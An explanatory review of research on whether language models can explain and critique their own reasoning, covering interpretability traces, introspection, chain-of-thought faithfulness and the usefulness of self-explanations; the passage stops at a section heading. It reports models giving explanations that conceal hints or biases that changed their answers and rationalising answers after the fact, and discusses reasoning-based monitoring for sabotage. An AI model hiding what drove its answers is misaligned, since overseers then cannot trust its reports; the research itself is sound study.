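# Whether language models can explain and critique their own reasoning

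## What would it mean for a model to explain, audit or revise its own reasoning?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions, and on request they also produce an account of how they reached an answer, a list of the mistakes in it, or a corrected version. Researchers disagree about how reliable this extra text is. A fluent explanation may describe what happened inside the program, or it may only resemble the explanations that people write. A correction may fix a wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about how a model works and what is meant by "reasoning", a word researchers use for at least three different things.

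### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. It processes the tokens through dozens of layers. In each layer, one component (attention) moves information between token positions and another (the multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every position. These numbers, called activations, are the model's internal state while it processes a particular text. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one.

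The weights are a separate set of numbers that fix how each layer turns one set of activations into the next, and they stay the same from one conversation to another. Developers set them by first training the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to change a particular behaviour. The network develops its own strategies during training, and programmers do not write procedures for tasks such as adding numbers or diagnosing an illness. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

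Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some products show this text to the user and others hide it.

### Three things called "its reasoning"

A model's reasoning could mean its chain of thought, which anyone can read, or the patterns of activations that represent intermediate results it does not write down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin" by way of an internal representation of Texas, a word that appears nowhere in the text. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model output "Sacramento".

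Models also have standing tendencies in their weights. A model that developers have fine-tuned to prefer risky options has that preference even when nobody is using it. Models can sometimes describe these tendencies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices described this tendency when asked. But a model's ability to describe a tendency is only weak evidence that it can describe a computation it has just performed.

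### How a model adds 36 and 59

The gap between a model's text and its activations is easiest to see in simple addition. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced part of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret. Its 30 million components, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then graphed how these features affect one another as the model works out the answer.

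The graph for this sum has two parallel routes. The first is approximate. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds another for "the sum is near 92". The second route is exact but computes only the last digit. The model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, as people memorise the one-digit addition table. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

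Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached its answer. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They describe no carrying step in the circuit, and they checked that the same features were active in the conversation where they asked the question.

The model's account is partly true, because the step with the 6 and the 9 has a counterpart in the trace. It also correctly shows that 36 + 59 = 95, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got that answer. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while the circuit that does the adding developed separately during training. The model's explanation therefore need not match its calculation.

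The trace is not fully reliable, because the substitute network is an imperfect copy, the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their successes for publication. Independent evidence does support the lookup step. The same "6 plus 9" feature is active when the model completes the year in a certain journal citation, and replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The absence of a carry is harder to establish because an incomplete trace can leave out steps, but the two routes are enough to produce the answer without one.

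### What each task requires

A model explains its reasoning by stating how or why that reasoning led to the answer, audits it by checking it against a standard, such as the rules of arithmetic or the evidence in a medical file, and revises it by changing it. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others, and what each task involves depends on which "reasoning" we mean.

A model doesn't need self-knowledge to audit written reasoning. It can check its own proof as it would check someone else's, provided it can recognise a bad step. Revising the reasoning only requires more writing, but it is hard to know whether anything needs fixing. Any competent reader could also explain the written steps. However, auditing, revising or explaining those steps doesn't show whether they produced the answer.

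To explain its activations, a model needs some route from its internal state to the words it outputs. To audit them, it also needs a standard for judging internal steps, and it is not clear what that standard should be. For example, "the sum is near 92" is sloppy as a complete calculation but fine as half of a two-part method. At present, researchers do most of this auditing, not the models themselves. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing can sometimes reveal worrying internal steps that are not clear from a model's responses.

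To revise its own activations, a model would have to change its internal state on purpose. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested this with a procedure borrowed from brain research, in which a person watches a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to raise it. Four open-weight models were told to repeat one fixed sentence over 50 turns while maximising a score. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, computed the score from a property such as positive sentiment, but the models saw only the number. Because the sentence was fixed, a model could raise the score only by changing its activations. In the main example, which used neutral sentences and a middle layer, the sentiment reading rose over the session whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random, so the rise was not evidence of control. Some other comparisons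 were statistically significant, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result does not rule out such control in stronger systems. It does weaken an earlier positive finding by Ji-An and colleagues, whose models could succeed by writing a sentence of the requested kind.

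A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, only the text it takes in, as Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* If a model writes that it will stop deferring to the user's guesses, the sentence may influence its next reply, but the tendency will return in the next conversation. A lasting revision requires training. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, would like self-description to help with that. Her example is a medical model that developers train to state that it ignores users' suggestions when making a diagnosis, in the hope that its behaviour will follow the statement. She presents this as a research goal and acknowledges that it may be impossible to enforce in general.

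### Four conditions on a self-report

A model that has learned from millions of human self-descriptions can produce a convincing one whether or not it is based on the model's internal states, so reading the description is not enough to tell. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) proposes four conditions that a description of an internal state must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness.

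It must first be accurate. Models sometimes claim knowledge that they lack, and the story about carrying the 1 fails here too.

However, a model can describe itself accurately just by repeating a phrase it learned in training, as when it correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard network design). Lindsey therefore also requires grounding, meaning that the description must depend causally on the thing described, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. Testing this requires changing the state and checking whether the description changes. Lindsey's method, concept injection, changes the state by adding the activation pattern of a chosen concept to a running model.

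His third condition, internality, concerns the path of that influence. Suppose a user has jailbroken a model, that is, tricked it past its restrictions. The model may produce several strange replies and then, with those replies in its context, output the diagnosis that someone has jailbroken it. The diagnosis is accurate and depends on the model's condition, but the influence ran through text the model had already written, so anyone with the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

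Lindsey's last and subtlest condition is a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must register internally that it has a thought before or while it reports one. Suppose experimenters stimulate a model so that it tends to output the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model might naturally begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation would supply the final word. This report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it could be a mere reflex. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He counts the answers as only indirect evidence and says he has not demonstrated such representations. A model may also meet the four conditions for some internal states and fail them for others.

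### How much should "introspection" demand?

Comșa and Shanahan require less of introspection than Lindsey does. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In the first of their two examples, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no way to read aloud. Its account most likely came from imitating human writers, so it does not meet their definition.

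The second case concerns sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the network gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Raising *T* makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it favours the most likely tokens. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then to judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn led to the report. It would fail Lindsey's internality condition,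 since the evidence passes through the output.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the thin definition is too broad. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake, you can correctly report a fever. Your report meets the thin definition because it is accurate and the fever caused it, but you have not introspected. Their thicker definition requires a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

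They also reran the temperature task on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, at settings from 0 to 2, and varied the kind of sentence they requested. Whatever the true setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. In a second study, each model judged its own temperature and also judged sentences by other models. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models were no more accurate about themselves than about other models.

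This works well as an objection to the thin definition, but it is weaker evidence about introspection in general than it looks. The formula applies the temperature, *T*, after the last layer, so for a given text the activations are identical at every temperature. The model's only internal clue to the temperature is how improbable it finds the words already sampled. Failure to detect temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can detect states that its activations do carry.

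Song and colleagues look for privileged access. In Li's testable version, a model has privileged access to itself if it describes itself better than a second model that sees the same inputs and outputs and has equivalent resources for training and for answering. Aoki and colleagues use a stricter version, in which an observer with only the text cannot reliably recover the fact about the model at all. They compare it to hunger, which you feel and others must infer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) acknowledges that whether language models have such access remains in dispute. Experiments that train models to describe themselves bear directly on this question.

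The choice of definition depends on what one wants from self-reports. Song and colleagues want to do without outside evaluators, so a report has to contain something an evaluator could not learn as easily. On the other side, Comșa and Shanahan make the fair point that, on some accounts of the human mind, people understand themselves with the same tools they use to understand others. If those accounts are right, strictly requiring privileged access would disqualify much of what we ordinarily call introspection in humans.

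### When people give their reasons

The classic evidence for that view of people comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. In another study, students memorised word pairs and later named a detergent. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide", and across eight such cues the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the word pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

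*Stranger than Fiction* calls the stockings case confabulation, in which a person who does not know the answer to a question gives one anyway, with no intention to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for a reason judge which causes would plausibly lead to such a choice and report those, rather than consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. This would explain why people cited the quality of the knit, which is a plausible reason to like stockings, instead of their position on the table.

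If people explain their own judgments from general knowledge, an outsider with the same knowledge should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file, rate her on four qualities, and report how various details had influenced each rating. Other people, who had seen only a summary of the details, guessed at the influences. The two sets of answers correlated at between .77 and .99. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at .94, and the outsiders' guesses at .98. People can therefore be right about their own minds without any special access to them, so a test that measures only accuracy can't show whether they have such access.

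The sceptical conclusion has been challenged. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reappraisal of the stockings case, argues that Nisbett and Wilson asked about the causes of a decision, when introspection is properly about the process of deciding. The distinction also applies to models. Which part of a prompt swayed an answer is a question about causes, while how the model added 36 and 59 is a question about process.

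Newer evidence on whether people have access to their own mental processes comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers inferred the real weightings from the choices. Reported and inferred weightings correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Observers who had seen all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weightings less accurately than the person did. People seem to have some privileged access to how they decide when they weigh attributes deliberately, but little when a shop display influences their choice.

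The model's explanation that it carried the 1 looks more like the stockings case. Anyone who knew how schools teach addition would give the same explanation without having looked inside the network. Models may also have something like the better access that Morris and colleagues found in people, but this has to be tested case by case, by comparing the model with an observer who has the same outside evidence.

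To audit its own reasoning, a model also needs a standard of correctness, because a step can be an error only relative to some standard. Even complete access to its own reasoning would not supply one. Some philosophers argue that the standard for a code, such as the genetic code by which triplets of DNA letters specify amino acids, can come only from a designer's intentions. Whether codes need designers therefore bears on what it means to find a mistake.

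## Does the reasoning a model writes out show how it reached its answer?

A mistake in a chain of thought affects the answer only if the answer depended on that step. A chain of thought can contain steps the model needs to reach its answer, like the partial products a person writes down during a long multiplication. It can also be an account the model writes alongside a separate computation in its activations, as when Claude described carrying the 1. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it names the factors that produced the answer, which is more likely when the model needs the written steps.

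A single pass through the network's layers, which produces one token, can carry out only a limited number of successive steps. The last layers' results can reach the first layers only as a written token. If a problem takes more successive steps than one pass allows, some intermediate results have to go through the text, where a reader can look for them. An easy problem doesn't require this, so the model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer. The model will then give the same answer whether the reasoning describes the real computation or invents a different one.

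### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

One way to catch an invented account is to influence the answer secretly and see whether the reasoning mentions the influence. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, then asked a new question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount that the models often picked the favoured letter and argued for it in detail, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the order of the options. (Barez and colleagues also give 36% as the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity.)

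The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the logic of this test. The prompts differ in one feature, which changes the answer, but no chain of thought mentions it, so the written reasoning can be at most part of the cause. The bias may have affected the answer directly, or it may have skewed the reasoning that led to it. In the second case, the model did use its written reasoning but didn't write down why it favoured B.

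In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model uses its written reasoning at all by cutting that reasoning short. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, cut each one off after every sentence, and asked for an answer at that point. If the answer is the same wherever they cut, the model did not need the rest of the reasoning.

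The researchers also put mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four TVs, and the model has to find the share of all Huhulians who have at least four. The model first multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue from there, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Changing the reasoning changed the answer, so the model was using its reasoning.

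How often this happened depended heavily on the task. On the algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest set right without reasoning, which left little room for improvement. A model can also depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

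Lanham and colleagues tested whether the extra text helps for some reason other than its meaning, such as by giving the network more passes in which to compute. They found no gain in accuracy when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. The result with the dots may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which filler tokens did help, particularly after training designed for it.

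Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion one. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. This fits the mechanical picture, because a more capable network can do more in a single pass. The larger model's reasoning may still have been accurate, just as someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 can correctly explain why. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check the text against.

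### How a hint trial works

Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the biased-prompt test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A trial runs as follows. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and the model answers C. They ask it again with an added line, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", and this time the model answers A. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought. If the text brings up the professor's view and relies on it, the model has acknowledged the hint. If it argues for A from the subject matter alone and never mentions the professor, it has not. If the model sticks with C, the trial drops out, because the hint had no visible effect. The score is a fraction:

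acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges using it in 10 of them, the score is 25%. Questions where the hint didn't change the answer are not counted. Random variation can inflate the number of changed answers, since a model may switch from C to A by chance. *CRoS* (2026) limits this by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer, and by counting only cases in which a wrong hint replaced a correct answer.

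Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including an opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and grading code that revealed the answer. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time in their tests, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In a further experiment, training increased how often models exploited the hints, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

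Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using the same six kinds of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The low figures from 2025 therefore don't hold for all reasoning models. They are also imprecise, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

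How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The models Young tested acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time and an answer they had supposedly given earlier 35.5% of the time. He also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young counted keywords and found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. He thinks this suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The difference doesn't establish suppression, because a final answer is short, has a different purpose and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

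*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that counting every unmentioned hint as a failure assumes a network's computation can be fully described as a series of steps. On this view, a chain of thought that omits the professor may be incomplete without being false. This is a good objection to using the score as a general measure of faithfulness. It is a weaker defense of the chain of thought in an individual trial, because the hint changed the answer there, and that is the fact a reader most needs to understand why the model chose A.

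### Asking the question backwards

Hints are artificial, and a line about a Stanford professor encourages the model to follow it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same fault in ordinary questions. They asked pairs of questions that should get opposite answers: whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X.

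Their main example compares the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, it answered No in 198 of 200 runs. The reasoning they print is that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, which would put the salt flat south of the river. But when they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs, this time reasoning that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense. Either chain of thought might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards No first and then found an argument to fit.

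The full test put 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 frontier models and collected ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards Yes or No across similar questions, and do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget had 0.04%, which is two pairs.

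These rates can't be compared with the much higher rates in the hint results, because the denominators differ. Chen and colleagues divide by the answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the many where no bias was at work. The strict thresholds Arcuschin and colleagues use also miss milder cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation. Rewording a question may change which facts the model retrieves, and the written reasoning may then accurately reflect how the model used them. As evidence against this, they found that some models kept the facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, for instance by giving a film a different release date. They could also partly detect the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began. They call the evidence preliminary and haven't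 settled which way the causation runs.

### When the answer is settled before the reasoning ends

Activations offer a more direct way to distinguish the reasoning a model needs from commentary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried three ways to predict the final answer at each point in the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model: training probes to read the answer from the activations, cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately, and using a different model to check whether the partial text had indicated an answer yet.

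On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the outside reader could predict the answer from the text. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods began near chance and mostly improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the outside reader gained accuracy, with 0 meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, accuracy from that model's activations and accuracy from its text rose at different rates.

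Even when a probe can predict the final answer early, later reasoning steps might still check that answer and occasionally overturn it. But when Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, they cut up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, so most of the text on the easy questions was unnecessary for getting them right. Backtracking and announcements of a sudden realisation seem more genuine. They appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the predicted answer, although not reliably at the same step.

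*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the first token of reasoning. The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, which reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The chain of thought often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. The researchers know that their intervention caused the change, but the written reasons are about something else.

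A single chain of thought can contain both steps that help produce the answer and steps that only appear to. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measures how each step changes the probability of the final answer and of the other answers the model considers along the way. It often finds a sharp transition to full confidence, after which the remaining steps have little effect. Stopping at that point shortened the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Judging a whole chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful can therefore hide a difference between its early and later steps.

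### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's written reasoning is not an explanation of how it reached its answer unless someone has verified it. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. They worry that a doctor who reads a textbook justification for a diagnosis may not realise that the model relied on a spurious correlation.

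Barez and colleagues require three things of a faithful chain of thought: its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. The soundness requirement is odd, because a model that reached its answer by a mistake, and reported the mistake, would fail it despite having given a good explanation. The other two requirements are closer to what people want from an explanation, and the experiments show models failing both. Barez and colleagues also describe silent correction, in which a model writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

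Barez and colleagues suspect that the network's design makes such failures hard to avoid. A model may recall that 12 × 12 is 144 while also computing the square root of 144 by another route, and one line of text can describe only one of them. If researchers delete that line, the model still gets 12 by the other route. But Barez and colleagues don't require the text to match the computation one to one, so parallel processing alone doesn't show that they are right.

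The evidence Barez and colleagues would accept is causal. Researchers could remove or reword a step and see whether the answer changes, or train a second model to distinguish the chain of reasoning that produced an answer from a plausible decoy. They could also find and alter the activations tied to a step. Passing such tests would show that the stated steps contributed to the answer, though Barez and colleagues grant that other factors could have contributed too.

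METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, applies a different standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and asks whether it holds enough information to reveal the kind of reasoning an overseer is looking for. Its researchers suspected that the hints in earlier studies were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is (A)" in one pass without needing to write about it.

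METR therefore made the clues harder. It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that the models had failed in ten out of ten attempts, each with one of 131 clues. Some clues gave the answer outright, and others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser inside an email. The answers were whole numbers that the models had almost no chance of guessing, so a model that now solved a problem had almost certainly used the clue. METR also estimated how likely the model was to work out each clue without written reasoning.

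In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned a clue. This test is looser than Chen's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. Under that stricter requirement, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR illustrates the difference with an invented chain of thought for the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The explanation is false because there was no dream, but anyone checking whether the model solved the problem honestly could tell that it had not.

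METR also tested that kind of checking directly. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt, and had it classify whether the model had used a clue. o3 correctly classified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. It still detected about 99% of the runs where the clue was so easy that it needed no written reasoning.

Two features of the design probably inflate these figures. First, the models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote a prompt to make the models use them, and that prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more. Second, the runs with clues were on problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues were on problems it sometimes could, so the checker may partly have been detecting failed attempts followed by an unexplained answer. Detecting this would still be useful to an overseer, but it would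 work less well where the model could have reached the same answer legitimately.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than about what the written reasoning needs to show. Barez and colleagues want it to explain why the model gave a particular answer, and leaving out one cause can make that explanation inadequate. METR wants to know whether a certain kind of reasoning took place, which even a misleading text can reveal. A run in which a model used a difficult clue and left no trace of it in the text would count against METR's view. METR already expects models to use easy hints without acknowledging them, so those cases don't count against it.

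Researchers still disagree about how much of the reasoning that people care about needs to be written down. METR, for instance, expects plans for sabotage to be complex enough that models will benefit from writing them out, but that may not hold for later models. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found that the answers of larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family could be read earlier on MMLU. A later model may easily use a clue that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to work through in writing, so METR's experiment needs to be repeated as models improve.

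Developers' statements about more recent models are mixed. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of its later behaviour, which could be true even if the reasoning doesn't give the causes of that behaviour. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's monitorability (how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning) is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

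## Do a model's explanations help predict what it will do?

Hint trials show whether a model's explanation leaves out one cause that the experimenters planted, but not how much a reader learns from an ordinary explanation. Suppose a model concludes that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. A reader who believes this will expect a different answer for a much younger patient, and probably the same answer for a patient who differs only in cholesterol. If the reader predicts the model's answers no better than someone who never saw the explanation, the explanation wasn't informative about the model.

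Counterfactual simulatability is how well a model's explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered versions of the original question, called counterfactuals. Measuring it requires a comparison with readers who haven't seen the explanation, because anyone who knows the subject can guess many of the answers.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 altered questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. All seven of their datasets contain questions with two possible answers. In some, the model must decide whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon leave, and in one it must decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

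For six of the datasets, the altered question is another real record that differs from the original in at most two features. Earlier methods edited the questions, which could produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues also wanted the two questions to be similar. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, that won't help anyone predict whether it thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

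In each trial, the model under study answers the original question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and the altered question, and predicts what the first model will answer. It then predicts again with the explanation in view. The first model's actual answer shows which predictions were right. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors and calculated a score they call Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

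NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 altered questions right without explanations and 79 with them. It gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A predictor that went from 90 to 93 would also score 30%, because it gained 3 of a possible 10 points. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. The score is a net figure, so a gain of 9 could also come from explanations that correct 14 predictions and spoil 5.

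All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Six of them show the range:

| Model giving the explanations | Correct predictions without them | Correct predictions with them | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
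| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Very small models gave less informative explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with size. The subject mattered more. Averaged over all the models, the NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so predictors did better without its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with human participants as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe that paper's results as positive too.

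### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the altered question wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women on a crossing. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. The stated principle does not explain why the men died in both versions.

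In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced executive, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the income questions, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not, so this case doesn't seem to be part of a general pattern of concealing bias.

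The label "highly misleading" is somewhat too strong. It applies even when no predictor would have been right without the explanation, so it includes questions that were hard to predict anyway. It also includes cases where the model might have answered differently on another run.

### Whose explanation helps?

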